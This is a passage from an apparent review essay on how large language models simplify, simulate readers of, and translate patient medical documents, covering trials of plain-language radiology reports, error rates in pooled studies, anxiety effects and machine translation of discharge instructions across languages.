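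*Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 99 people recruited online. The people and the models read intensive care discharge summaries and answered eight questions about the content, such as whether they knew the names of all their medicines, and two about how clear the text was. The models came closer to the human answers on content than on clarity. On content, all four also matched people with a degree slightly better than people without one. The same group's earlier experiment, *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (2025), found a similar pattern with GPT-4, which matched the usual answer of people with a degree on 88% of content questions and the usual answer of people without one on 72%.

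Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, made two mistakes that could be especially misleading for a hospital. For three of the four summaries, it almost always said it could identify details such as the diagnosis or medicines, while between 54% and 87% of people said the information was not provided or they did not know. When playing someone with little education, it also rated the text as less clear than such people did, who most often called three of the four summaries "very clear". The model thus portrayed less educated readers as unsure of themselves but able to find the answer, when many real readers were satisfied with the text even though they could not find the answer in it.

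The people who answered "not provided" may have been right, since some details were absent or only hinted at, and the model may have inferred what the summary did not state. Either way, a hospital using this simulated patient would not have learned that readers could not find the information.

When asked whether a summary contained particular information (four questions per summary), Claude Opus 4.6 gave the most common human answer 83% of the time, compared with 24% for Sonnet 4.5. But no model reproduced the spread of human opinions about clarity. Ma and colleagues point out that simulation works best for groups whose members answer alike, while readability tests are most needed where readers differ. They recommend using simulation for early screening, alongside tests with people.

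More capable models will not necessarily make better simulated patients. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, used reading tests that 2,359 Norwegian schoolchildren had taken. The children in their main comparison group answered 69% of the questions correctly. The researchers told six models to answer like a typical ten- or eleven-year-old who might make mistakes, but the models got 96% to 98% right. The more capable model in each company's pair matched the children less closely. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the children's than any of the models did.

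A model told to read badly still has the whole text and understands nearly all of it. *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* (2026), a paper about charts, explains that a model playing someone with low literacy reads without difficulty and only imitates descriptions of difficulty in its answers. Balog and Bakken got more realistic results by letting the model extract only a limited number of statements from the text and then making it answer from those alone. Nobody appears to have tested this method on discharge letters.

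*DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares how well eight models explain discharge instructions to simulated patients with different personalities and levels of health literacy. Before each quiz, the researchers removed the medical details from the simulated patient's description, so that it had to rely on what the model had told it. Simulated patients taught by the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 0.72 out of 1. Jang and colleagues describe the benchmark as a way to decide which systems are ready for testing with people, and say that it does not measure real learning.

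That is probably the right use for simulated readers of letters too. If a strong model cannot find the date of the next blood test, a patient is unlikely to either, and the hospital can correct the letter before anyone sees it. But a patient may still miss a date that the model finds.

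## Cancer scans and other radiology reports: understanding, errors and anxiety

Unlike the readers in Tübingen and Turin, the 200 people with cancer in a Munich trial read reports on their own CT scans. Philipp Prucker, Felix Busch and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich describe the experiment in *A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification* (2025). Patients who received a plain-language version read it much faster and felt they understood it far better. But some of the plain-language versions contained severe errors, and one that the researchers considered free of errors included a reassurance that the radiologist had not written.

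### The Munich trial

The patients had come for routine scans to check whether their cancer had grown, shrunk or spread. In April and May 2025, the researchers alternately assigned them to receive the radiologist's original report or a plain-language version, with 100 patients in each group. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta that hospitals can run on their own computers, wrote the plain-language versions, and a radiologist had to review each one.

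Alternation is predictable, like Turin's division by odd and even ages, so it could have influenced whom staff invited. The trial was also open-label, meaning that the type of report was not hidden from patients, which is a particular problem when the main results are patients' own ratings.

The median reading time fell from 7 minutes to 2, and the average Flesch-Kincaid grade from 13.7 to 8.9. Patients also rated nine statements on a seven-point scale, covering how much effort the report took, how well they understood it and what they thought of it. These ratings measure perceived comprehension. The shorter reading time is an improvement only if patients still learned as much, and the main outcomes did not test this with questions that had a right answer, such as whether the tumours had shrunk.

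The odds ratio for understanding was 13.3, so the odds of a high rating were 13.3 times as high with the plain-language report as with the standard one. Odds are the number of people who give a high rating for each person who doesn't, so this does not mean that patients understood thirteen times as much. If 30% of patients with the standard report gave a high rating, the odds would be 0.43. Multiplying by 13.3 gives odds of 5.7, or about 85% of patients with the plain-language version. Yee reports even higher odds ratios for clarity (20.6) and readability (42.2) in *LLMs improve patient comprehension of oncologic CT reports*.

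Radiologists also looked for errors in the plain-language versions and graded how serious they were.

| Share of plain-language versions with | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A factual error | – | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| An omission | 2% | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| An inappropriate addition | 1% | 2% | – | 3% |

One version can contain several kinds of error, so the rows may overlap. Between 7% and 16% of the versions contained an error, and between 4% and 8% contained a severe one. These figures probably describe the model's uncorrected text, while the patients rated text that a radiologist had reviewed.

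*AI Simplifies Patients' Comprehension of CT Reports* (The ASCO Post, 2025) reports that the researchers advise patients not to have a chatbot simplify their report without a physician's help. They did not test patients doing this, but someone using the same model, Llama 3.3, alone would have had no protection from its severe errors. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger and would probably make fewer such errors.

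### "A common finding"

In one of the paper's examples, nonseminoma, a cancer that usually starts in the testicle, had spread to a patient's lungs. The radiologist also noted "a small pericardial effusion", which the plain-language version described as fluid around the heart that is "a common finding". According to the caption, which Yee reproduces, the example contains no errors.

"Fluid around the heart" translates the medical term, but "a common finding" is an addition, since the radiologist gave the size of the effusion without saying how often such effusions occur. The addition is true in general, because small effusions appear on many chest scans and often cause no trouble. This may be why the researchers did not count it as an error.

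But a patient is likely to take it as a statement about their own heart and conclude that the fluid is nothing to worry about. That may well be right, but the model could have written the same words for a healthy 40-year-old. In someone with metastatic cancer, fluid around the heart can also come from the cancer or its treatment, and the doctors may want to check that it isn't increasing. A finding that is common among everyone who has a chest scan isn't necessarily harmless, and it may have a different cause in people with cancer.

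Leaving out all reassurance would cause problems too. *Improving patient understanding of oncology imaging* describes an evaluation at a specialist cancer hospital, in which radiologists and patient representatives judged simplified reports on bowel and lung cancer. One concern was that calling a haemangioma a "tumour" might distress patients. A haemangioma is a benign growth of blood vessels, so "tumour" is technically correct, but a cancer patient who reads the word without being told the growth is harmless will probably think the cancer has spread.

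Reassurance about the effusion depends more on the patient than reassurance about the haemangioma does. Once a radiologist is sure that a growth is a haemangioma, it is benign in any patient. Whether a small effusion matters depends on its cause, whether it has grown since the last scan and whether the patient is short of breath. A model given only the scan report may have none of this information. An addition is therefore fairly safe when it follows from the finding alone, and risky when it depends on facts that the model doesn't have.

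A more careful version could still be kind. It might explain that small amounts of fluid often cause no problems, that the oncologist can tell the patient whether this fluid needs checking, and that new breathlessness is a reason to call. This also adds information, but without claiming to know how the patient is doing.

Early models sometimes added unsupported reassurance when they simplified radiology reports. In *ChatGPT makes medicine easy to swallow*, radiologists examined 45 simplified versions that ChatGPT wrote from three made-up reports. One version stated that the "brain does not seem to be damaged" and another that there were "no signs of cancer in the thyroid gland", but neither claim had any basis in the original. A growing mass of up to 22 millimetres became a "small, abnormal growth that has gotten bigger". The radiologists listed potentially harmful conclusions for 16 of the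 45 versions (36%).

A summary can also mislead through emphasis, even if it contains no false statements. In *Evaluating the quality and understandability of radiology report summaries generated by ChatGPT* (2025), Sunshine and colleagues collected 120 clinician ratings of summaries of 30 brain and spine reports. The clinicians found no fabricated findings, but in 18% of the ratings they thought the summary underplayed a significant finding, and in 12% that it overplayed an insignificant one.

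Other additions frighten people for no reason. *Development and expert radiologist validation of a custom pipeline for simplification* describes a tool that explains CT reports on colorectal cancer in English and Hindi. Radiologists judged 97 of 100 explanations accurate. One of the other three described thickened tissue after an operation as the cancer coming back. Another presented a thickened bladder wall as a sign that the disease was progressing. The third wrongly implied that the patient had had surgery.

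The same tool never missed a cancer finding or anything else that needed action, but it left out minor findings, such as kidney cysts and small benign bone changes, in 39% of reports. This keeps the text short and less alarming, but patients who open the original report will find "cyst" with no explanation and may wonder why nobody mentioned it.

Alabed and colleagues note that a radiologist who expects the patient to read the report may recommend referral to a multidisciplinary team meeting instead of writing that the scan suggests cancer. A doctor will understand that the radiologist suspects cancer. An AI model asked to explain the recommendation must either describe a meeting of specialists, which tells the patient little, or state a suspicion that the radiologist chose not to put in writing.

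### Thirty-eight studies and 12,922 reports

The review by Alabed and colleagues is broader, although its search ended on 11 November 2025, a week before the Munich trial appeared. The Sheffield-led team found 38 studies, in which 387 lay people and 121 clinicians assessed 12,922 simplified reports. Thirty-five of the studies used OpenAI's models to write reports. On a five-point scale, lay readers rated the understandability of the original reports at 2.16 on average and the simplified ones at 4.04. Among studies with ratings of both, the pooled difference was 2.0 points.

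The review also states that lay people found the simplified reports 87% more understandable, based on a rise in the average rating from 2.16 to 4.04. A percentage increase is meaningful only if zero on the scale means no understanding, and this scale starts at 1. If the same five answers had been numbered from 0 to 4, the averages would have been 1.16 and 3.04, an improvement of 162%. The two averages also come from partly different sets of studies. The difference of 2.0 points has neither problem, so it is the better figure.

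Even so, 2.0 is an average of very different results, ranging from 0.66 to 2.96 points. The reviewers estimated that real differences between the studies account for about 89% of this variation, and chance for the rest. The two studies that randomly assigned patients to an original or a simplified report had results near opposite ends of the range. One found a difference of 2.90 points among cancer patients, while the other, a pilot trial at the University of Vermont Medical Center, found a difference of 0.66 points, which could have been due to chance.

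The reviewers also point out that readers may recognise the AI version by its style and rate it accordingly. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT*, the researchers didn't tell 61 patients which of two reports came from ChatGPT. They still found the ChatGPT version easier to understand, by 1.19 points for a simple case and 1.60 for a complicated one, and trusted the two about equally. In a study from the review, 32 patients trusted the radiologist's report slightly more (4.48 against 4.09 out of 5).

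### Two error rates from the same studies

Thirteen of the studies reported how many simplified reports contained any error. Alabed and colleagues put the pooled rate at 7.2%, although the same studies found errors in 353 of 7,774 reports, or 4.5%.

Both figures are valid, but they weight the studies differently. The 4.5% comes from counting all the reports together, so the largest studies dominate it. The 7.2% comes from a random-effects model, which assumes that the true error rate differs from study to study and estimates the average of those rates. The model gives more weight to studies with more precise results, but when the studies disagree a lot, precision matters less and small studies count almost as much as large ones.

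Suppose one study finds 20 errors in 1,000 reports (2%) and another finds 12 in 100 (12%). Combining the reports gives 32 errors in 1,100, or 2.9%, while weighting the studies equally gives 7%. A random-effects estimate would normally fall between 2.9% and 7%.

The gap between 4.5% and 7.2% therefore suggests that the larger studies tended to find fewer errors, perhaps because reviewers with thousands of texts read each one less closely. The pooled rate of 7.2% is probably the better guess for a new hospital, but its margin of error (5.1% to 10.0%) applies to the average of all such studies. The hospital's own rate could be well outside that range, depending on the model, the prompt, the type of scan and what its radiologists count as an error.

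The pooled rate of clinically significant errors was 0.9% (38 of 4,037 reports), based on only two studies. The review doesn't identify them beside the figure, but the total matches one study of 1,982 reports plus three texts for each of the 685 spine reports in *Patient-centered radiology reports with generative artificial intelligence*. If those are the two studies, the 0.9% applies only to GPT-3.5, which was already old when the review appeared.

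In Munich, 4% of the plain-language versions had a severe factual error and 4% had a severe omission. With only 100 versions, the true rate for each could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%, so the difference from the review's 0.9% may be smaller than it looks. The difference is probably real, though, because a cancer restaging report compares many sites with earlier scans, which gives a model more chances to confuse details than an ordinary X-ray report does. The studies may also have used different definitions of a serious error. A hospital that sent out 100,000 unchecked plain-language reports a year would send about 900 with a clinically significant error at the review's rate, and at least 4,000 at Munich's.

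Clinicians' average ratings do not reveal these rare errors. On five-point scales, clinicians gave the simplified reports 4.45 for accuracy and 4.53 for completeness, but 3.93 for suitability for release to patients and 3.79 for having no potential for harm. Each average draws on different studies, so they are only roughly comparable. But a clinician could reasonably rate nearly every report as accurate and still not want to release them without reading them first. GPT-4 scored higher for accuracy than GPT-3.5 (4.77 against 4.09), which suggests that newer models would also make errors less often.

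The review also found that simplified reports were often longer than the originals because the models added definitions and explanations. Longer versions of German discharge summaries lost less information, but extra length does not always help. At the cancer hospital that flagged the word "tumour", radiologists rated short summaries of lung cancer reports as more correct and more complete than full-length rewrites, though the pattern was different for bowel cancer reports.

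### What the pooled studies did not measure

The largest gap in the review is in measuring how well patients understand simplified reports, and Alabed and colleagues call for future studies to test this with questions. The Munich trial does not fill that gap. None of the 38 studies examined simplified reports in routine use, and none involved patients in designing them.

No study in the review had patients use an LLM on their own reports, and the reviewers excluded studies that dealt only with conversations with chatbots. The review's error rates come from prompts that researchers wrote, applied to complete reports. A patient may paste in half a report or ask a leading question, such as whether a shadow on the lung is "just an infection", so the review cannot show how often patients get a wrong answer when they use a chatbot without help.

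Studies have since begun to cover routine use and patients' own reports. At the two children's hospitals where few families opened the plain-language page, 92.6% of survey respondents said they understood their child's result better, according to *Translating the report works*, an article by the Brazilian vendor RT Medical. These families had presumably chosen to open the page and then to answer the survey, so the figure does not describe families in general. RT Medical also describes a study at Emory University in Atlanta, in which patients used a GPT-5 application to read explanations of their own scans. The application combined summaries with clickable terms and videos, and patients' self-rated understanding rose. Clinicians had edited the summaries, so the study still did not test a chatbot used alone.

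### Whether clearer reports reduce anxiety

Two experiments published in 2026 examined how simplified reports affect people's feelings, and they reached different results. In the Saudi-led trial with 803 online workers, a simplified brain scan report raised test scores only slightly and left anxiety unchanged, with an average score of 3.24 compared with 3.23 for the original report. Alarifi and colleagues measured anxiety by asking about worry, unease and dwelling on pain. They simplified the report with a question that a patient might well type into ChatGPT: "Can you explain this radiology report in simple terms?"

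They also found that people who understood the report better were somewhat more anxious (a correlation of 0.18), as were people with higher health literacy (0.28). They call this a "paradox of clarity" and argue that not understanding a report can protect people from worry.

That conclusion goes further than the data. The researchers randomly assigned the type of report but not how well people understood it, so the correlations may reflect other differences between people, such as how carefully they answered. More than 80% of the participants had a degree, yet 73% scored below "adequate" (23 out of 36) on a health literacy reading test. This is strange, and could be because people rushed through a survey that paid 25 cents. People who hurried would score low on both tests and might also feel little about a stranger's brain scan.

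The trial also could not have detected the paradox by comparing the two groups. Based on the published figures, each extra point on the understanding test was associated with about 0.11 points more anxiety. The simplified report raised understanding by only 0.17 points, so even if understanding caused all of that anxiety, the report would have added about 0.02 points, far too little to detect among 803 people. The trial is therefore weak evidence for or against the paradox. The researchers do not report whether simplification affected people with low and high literacy differently.

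The lung-screening study by Serna and colleagues compared people with different literacy levels. Online volunteers read three reports, each with a ChatGPT summary that a radiologist had checked: one with no sign of cancer, one with no sign of cancer but several complicated incidental findings, and one highly suspicious for cancer. Anxiety fell after people read each summary. It fell most among people who rated their English as low, and people with low or middling health literacy reported a larger fall than those with high health literacy.

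The design may have exaggerated both this fall and the gains in comprehension, because everyone read the original report first and some of the alarm might have faded anyway. RSNA reports that the volunteers were asked to imagine themselves as patients, which is a poor test of how people react to their own results.

The difference between the two experiments may also come from the reports themselves. A summary of a clear lung scan can truthfully reassure people that it shows no cancer. A plain explanation of an uncertain brain finding may leave people knowing what the scan showed but not whether it matters. In the lung study, people who commented often asked for more guidance on what to do next and how urgent it was.

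A good explanation should make worry fit the risk, so less anxiety is not always better. The patient-centred pathology report tested in Michigan improved that fit. In the lung study, anxiety fell even for the suspicious result. People may have been relieved to know what would happen next, or the summary may have sounded milder than the finding deserved, and an average anxiety score cannot show which.

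People's planned next steps are more informative. After reading the summaries, more people planned to wait for a scheduled appointment instead of contacting their doctor the same day. The shift was largest for the harmless but complicated report and smaller for the suspicious one, so people did respond to the difference. Waiting a few days with a suspicious lung scan is usually safe if the patient has an appointment, but dangerous if they wrongly assume that somebody has booked one.

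### Reading a serious result before anyone has called

Because US hospitals often release results as soon as they are final, a patient may first read about a serious finding on a phone. Alabed and colleagues cite a published case of a patient who read about the death of her fetus before a clinician had explained it. Jae Ho Sohn, the corresponding author of the lung-screening study, told RSNA that patients and radiology colleagues had described the distress such reports cause, and that primary care doctors were getting more calls about them.

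*How to implement a radiologist led whole-body MRI screening program* recounts another case, which a patient had described on social media. At 8:30 one evening, she received a screening scan report that mentioned a "splenic artery aneurysm", a bulge in the artery that supplies the spleen. Her appointment with a nurse practitioner was one to two days away, and she had no number to call in the meantime. After a quick online search, she believed she had a 10% chance of imminent rupture and death, and drove to the emergency room in a panic.

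These individual cases don't show how often early reading does harm. Patients generally want their results quickly and, as Alabed and colleagues note, prefer to see them before an appointment so that they can prepare. A delay would spare some people a terrible evening but make many others wait, including those whose scans are clear. Having nothing to read in the meantime may not be any kinder to anxious patients.

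An explanation attached to the report could have helped the woman with the aneurysm by telling her what the term means, that doctors often just monitor small ones, and when to seek help. But the risk of rupture depends on the aneurysm's size and is higher in pregnancy, so a model that called every splenic artery aneurysm "a common finding" would eventually reassure someone who needed treatment.

Having a clinician check the explanation first takes time. AuntMinnie's *Large language models help patients understand radiology reports* describes the Vermont pilot trial, in which Kayla Berigan and colleagues tested summaries from Bard, an early Google chatbot, with 99 patients. Staff had to edit 80% of the summaries substantially to remove speculative or overconfident statements, according to *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication*. Patients waited a median of roughly three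 to four days for the simplified report. By then, many patients with access to the original would have read it, searched for its terms online or pasted it into a chatbot. Newer models should need less editing, but if a report becomes final on a Friday evening, a clinician may still not check the explanation until Monday.

Hospitals could avoid much of that wait by preparing explanations of common findings in advance, as the whole-body screening programme has done. Ordinary software could then attach the right one as soon as the report is final. These explanations have the same weakness as pathology templates: a general explanation of an effusion can't take account of the patient's cancer. But their writers can at least choose wording that is true for everyone who might receive it.

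A clear explanation may make the worst results harder to receive. A patient who doesn't know the word "metastases" may remain uncertain until the doctor calls, while one who reads that the cancer has spread knows at once, possibly alone and late at night. Patients differ in whether they would want to find out this way, so a hospital could ask them before the scan. It could also put a telephone number on the report, which might have helped the woman with the aneurysm as much as any explanation. But staff would have to answer the calls, and the Royal College of Radiologists warns that UK radiology departments do not have the capacity to handle large numbers of patients' questions.

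## Discharge instructions translated for patients who do not read English

The NYU and Duke studies admitted only patients who could read English, which left out a group that American hospitals serve particularly badly. People have limited English proficiency if they speak, read or understand English less than very well. In 2024, the US had 28.5 million such people aged five and over, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026). Among adults in this group, 62% speak Spanish, followed by Chinese at 7% and Vietnamese at 3%, and the rest speak many other languages, according to *Language Barriers in Health Care* by Gonzalez-Barrera, Hamel and colleagues (2024).

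Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received discharge instructions in it. Many hospitals stock translated leaflets on common illnesses, but *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (2021) explains that instructions for one person, such as which clinic to attend on Thursday and which records to bring, are harder to provide. Emergency departments often have no way to order a written translation of these. When they can order one, a professional translation may arrive within two hours in exceptional cases but more often takes several days, and by then the patient has left.

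Patients with limited English proficiency have more medication errors and more unplanned return visits to emergency departments. In a survey cited by *MedCOD* (2025), 30% of adults in this group reported trouble understanding a doctor's instructions in the previous three years, and 27% had trouble following a prescription. It is unclear how much of this harm comes from untranslated written instructions, because these patients are also about three times as likely to lack health insurance, and many have trouble talking to their doctors.

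### The 2024 test in three languages

Ryan Brewster and colleagues compared free software with a professional translation service in *Performance of ChatGPT and Google Translate for Pediatric Discharge Instruction Translation* (*Pediatrics*, 2024). The professional service, Google Translate and ChatGPT running GPT-4 each translated 20 standardised discharge instructions for childhood conditions into Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Haitian Creole (Healio, 2024). Raters scored all 180 translations on how much of the information they kept, how well they read, whether the meaning was the same and how much harm any error could do. They also chose the version they liked best.

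In Spanish and Portuguese, the software did about as well as the professionals, with few errors that could matter clinically. But in Haitian Creole, 33.3% of ChatGPT's translations had potentially significant errors, compared with 23.3% of Google's and 8.3% of the professionals' (Medical Xpress, 2024). These percentages would fit 20, 14 and 5 out of 60 ratings for each source, with three ratings per text. The gap between the software and the professionals is therefore fairly solid, but the gap between ChatGPT and Google could easily be due to chance.

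Raters choosing among three versions preferred the professional one 48.3% of the time in Haitian Creole and 43.3% in Portuguese, but only 15% in Spanish. Random choice would give about 33%.

The models in this test are now old, and the texts were unusually easy. Standardised instructions have been edited, whereas instructions a doctor writes at the end of a shift may contain typing errors, abbreviations and half-sentences.

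### Real instructions, newer models

Two later studies used real discharge instructions from children's hospitals. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) divided 34 instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital into 148 sections. Professional translators scored each section without knowing whether a person or a machine had translated it. An error counted as clinically impactful if it could delay or impair care or harm the patient.

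| Share with a clinically impactful error | Sections, machine | Sections, professional | Whole instructions, machine | Whole instructions, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

By this standard, even among the professionally translated Chinese instructions, more than half contained at least one error that could affect care. Professional translation is probably worse than hospitals assume, and the scorers were probably strict as well. It is not fair to expect 100% accuracy from machine translation.

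The hospital chose a Microsoft product built only for translation, rather than an LLM, because its staff feared that an LLM would invent content. So we can infer little from the Somali figure about how ChatGPT would translate the same text.

In a Boston study, *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o translated 20 doctors' instructions into six languages, and 42 linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated its translations and professional ones from 1 to 5. GPT-4o was about level with the professionals for overall quality in Bengali (3.6 against 3.5) and Spanish. It scored much lower than they did in Armenian (2.4 against 3.6) and did similarly poorly in Somali. Arabic and Chinese fell in between.

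In a third method, a professional linguist corrected GPT-4o's draft. Raters liked these versions best, choosing them 46.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for purely professional translations. The corrected drafts took an average of 7.1 minutes to produce, while the professional translations took 16.8.

A short correction time did not always mean the draft was good. In Armenian, correcting a draft took 11.2 minutes, hardly less than the 13.0 minutes needed to translate from scratch, as one would expect with a bad draft. The Somali drafts were also bad, but the linguist spent only 3.9 minutes on each, and the corrected versions still scored below the professional translations for completeness and fluency. The linguist may have trusted the drafts too much. A hospital that measured only speed would rank Somali first and miss these quality problems.

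Other tests mostly fit the same pattern. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues) found that GPT-4 and Google Translate translated at least 90% of sentences correctly into Spanish and Chinese but did less well in Russian. Even at 90%, a ten-sentence instruction has only about a one-in-three chance of being entirely correct, if errors are independent. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), a small pilot, found Claude Sonnet's translations clinically acceptable, with one case flagged for regional vocabulary.

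The most recent models may have closed much of the gap. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 on 22 leaflets about vaccines and cancer in eight languages. Each model translated a leaflet and then, without seeing the original, translated its own version back into English. Software scored how closely the result matched the original in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. Haitian Creole scored 0.955 and Spanish 0.954.

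That would be a remarkable change from 2024, but the measure is weak. The researchers acknowledge that it can miss an invented dose or a change from "take" to "do not take". It also seems to reward literal wording, since professional translations put through the same process scored between 0.92 and 0.94, below the averages for Claude (0.987) and GPT-5.1 (0.957). A second measure, which compared the models' translations directly with professional ones, did give higher scores to languages with more text online. The leaflets are also public, so they may have been in the models' training data, although shuffling the sentences usually made no difference to the scores.

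Today's models are very probably much better at Haitian Creole than GPT-4 was. But measuring how often they make dangerous mistakes when translating a real doctor's instructions requires bilingual readers, and this study had none.

### Why quality depends on the language

LLMs have far more text to learn from in some languages than in others. Spanish, Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese each make up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages that developers use for training, while Tagalog and Haitian Creole each make up less than 0.1%. Medical writing is a small part of any language's web pages, so a model's training data may include the Spanish for "nasogastric tube" (a feeding tube that runs through the nose to the stomach) thousands of times and the Somali only a handful of times, if at all. With so few examples, the model may be no more likely to produce the right term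 than a wrong one. One of the Seattle translations told parents to check the position of the "test tube" before each feed.

Translation quality depends less on how many people speak a language than on how much they and their hospitals have published online. Specialised products are also harder to train in some languages. The Seattle team could give the software 1,917 approved Spanish documents to learn from but only 216 Chinese ones, and the vendor did not offer this extra training for Somali. The extra training helped only in Vietnamese, so adding more text does not reliably improve translations.

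A shortage of online text can't fully explain why AI translates some languages worse than others. Chinese has plenty of text, but the Chinese translations did badly in Seattle, perhaps because Chinese grammar is so unlike English. Researchers usually class Bengali as short of online text, yet GPT-4o's Bengali translations matched the professional ones. A hospital therefore has to test each language it plans to use, and test it again when the model changes.

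### "Yellow Zone: I do not feel good"

One of the worst errors in the Seattle study was an easily missed omission from a child's asthma plan. These plans often use traffic-light colours, with green for a good day, yellow for worsening symptoms and red for an emergency. The English instruction for the yellow zone, written in the child's voice, said "I need to take rescue medications" along with the usual controller medicines, to keep from getting worse. The machine translation included the heading and "I do not feel good" but left out the rest, including the instruction to take rescue medications.

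Suppose a child starts wheezing at two in the morning. The parent finds the plan and recognises the yellow zone, but it only describes the child as not feeling good and gives no instructions. The list of medicines may still be further down, and a parent who has managed asthma for years would reach for the rescue inhaler anyway. But a parent whose child was diagnosed that week may not know that one inhaler is for attacks and the other for every day, and could reasonably wait until the symptoms match the red zone.

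Someone who reads English could find the missing sentence in seconds by checking the original, but this parent can't, and the translation reads well without it. Another Seattle error was more obvious: the translation warned of "changes in poetry" after surgery where the English had "changes in sensation". That would puzzle readers, who might then ask about it. As models improve, the absurd errors will probably disappear first, leaving fewer errors, but ones that readers have no reason to question.

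Wu and colleagues found several subtler errors when professional translators reviewed emergency instructions in Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese. In a text about bleeding in pregnancy, Google Translate turned "dates" into the Albanian word for appointments. ChatGPT dropped "fetal" from "fetal heart rate", so a woman could have thought a statement about her baby's heart was about her own. The reviewers did not class any of ChatGPT's errors as potentially harmful, which seems too lenient for the missing "fetal". They objected when the tools translated medicine names, because patients need the English names at American pharmacies.

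A doctor who doesn't speak the language can roughly check the translation by having different software translate it back into English. This would have revealed the missing asthma instruction, but it might miss a technically correct word that no patient uses.

### Translating a text that a model has already simplified

An accurate translation of a difficult text is still difficult. The English instructions in the 2025 Boston study were at about a tenth- to twelfth-grade level, and a faithful Somali version would be just as hard to read. So patients with both limited English and limited health literacy need the text translated and simplified, and either step can go wrong.

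Rewriting discharge instructions in shorter sentences and common words before translation probably helps any translator make fewer mistakes. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Translate for Diabetes Education Material* (2016) found that the software of the time translated "Stop smoking" perfectly into Spanish and Chinese but made more mistakes as the English got harder.

Discharge instructions that are simplified and then translated can pick up errors at both steps. If 7% of simplified texts contained an error and 7% of translations independently introduced another, 13.5% of patients would receive a text with at least one error (1 − 0.93² = 0.135). The two steps also need different checks. If the simplified English has lost the advice to repeat a scan in six months, a translator who compares the Spanish only with that English won't notice the omission. A clinician has to compare the simplified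 version with the record before anyone translates it.

Radiologists, not patients, judged the output of the tool that explains bowel cancer scans in English and Hindi. Anyaegbuna and colleagues leave both patient comprehension and translation at a chosen reading level to future work. The Boston and Seattle studies also relied on ratings. At Duke, English speakers rated their understanding of the original notes far above what their test scores justified, and there is no obvious reason why readers of Spanish or Somali would judge their own understanding more accurately.

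### The US rule on human review

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health care, including discrimination based on national origin. Youdelman and de Kervor (2025), in *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557*, explain that it covers virtually every hospital, clinic and insurer, because nearly all take federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services added a requirement that a qualified human translator review machine translations when the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex or technical language (Code of Federal Regulations, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*). Discharge instructions would probably always meet at least one of these conditions.

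Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* reports that the department had concluded from earlier studies that error rates were "unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings". But its later guidance, from late 2024, which Anyaegbuna and colleagues quote, allows a hospital to hand over an unchecked machine translation in "exigent circumstances" if a qualified translator checks it as soon as practicable.

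The translation requirement was still in the regulations in July 2026. A federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025, but only those on gender identity, and HHS said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections on national origin. In July 2026, HHS ended liability under a related law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, for policies that disadvantage a group unintentionally. That change does not alter the wording of the translation requirement, but it may weaken patients' position, since hospitals that fail to translate seldom do so out of hostility.

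Anyaegbuna and colleagues raise the possibility that, where qualified translators are scarce, requiring them to review machine translations might lead hospitals to provide no translation. They add that their results cannot justify relaxing the requirement.

Emergency departments lacked a way to order translations well before 2024, so the review requirement is not the main reason patients go without translated instructions. But doctors in a hurry were already using Google Translate, and some of their patients may now get instructions only in English. Those patients can still translate the page with a phone app, since the rule binds hospitals and not families. If a hospital follows the rule strictly, patients may end up using unreviewed translations at home, where the software may be worse and nobody will check the result.

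Whether an unreviewed translation is better than none depends on the language. The Somali translations had errors in 92% of sections, so the Somali parents in Seattle would have been better off with the English page and an interpreter to read it aloud in Somali, which the 2021 article on Google Translate describes as the best option when no written translation is available. Spanish has the strongest case for an exemption from review, since machine and professional translations had clinically impactful errors in an equal share of sections. However, of 34 complete sets of instructions, 8 had such an error when translated by machine and 4 when translated by professionals, so there may be a real difference. Exempting Spanish could get instructions to most patients with limited English proficiency sooner, but it would not help speakers of rarer languages, on whose behalf people argue for allowing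 unreviewed translations.

For them, having translators correct drafts looks more promising than dropping the review. At the average speeds in Boston, a translator could finish more than twice as many instructions in a day, although the Armenian times show that this fails when the drafts are poor. Allowing review afterwards also makes sense when a patient leaves at midnight. But if the translator later finds that the asthma plan lacks its most important line, somebody has to phone the family and tell them in their language.

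## Blood test explanations at Stanford and in Google search

Blood test results contain little text, but patients still need the numbers explained. For each substance measured, a portal typically shows the patient's value, a reference range and a flag if the value is outside it. More than 90% of US portal users look at their laboratory results, according to *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* (Lustria, Atrinawati and colleagues, 2026).

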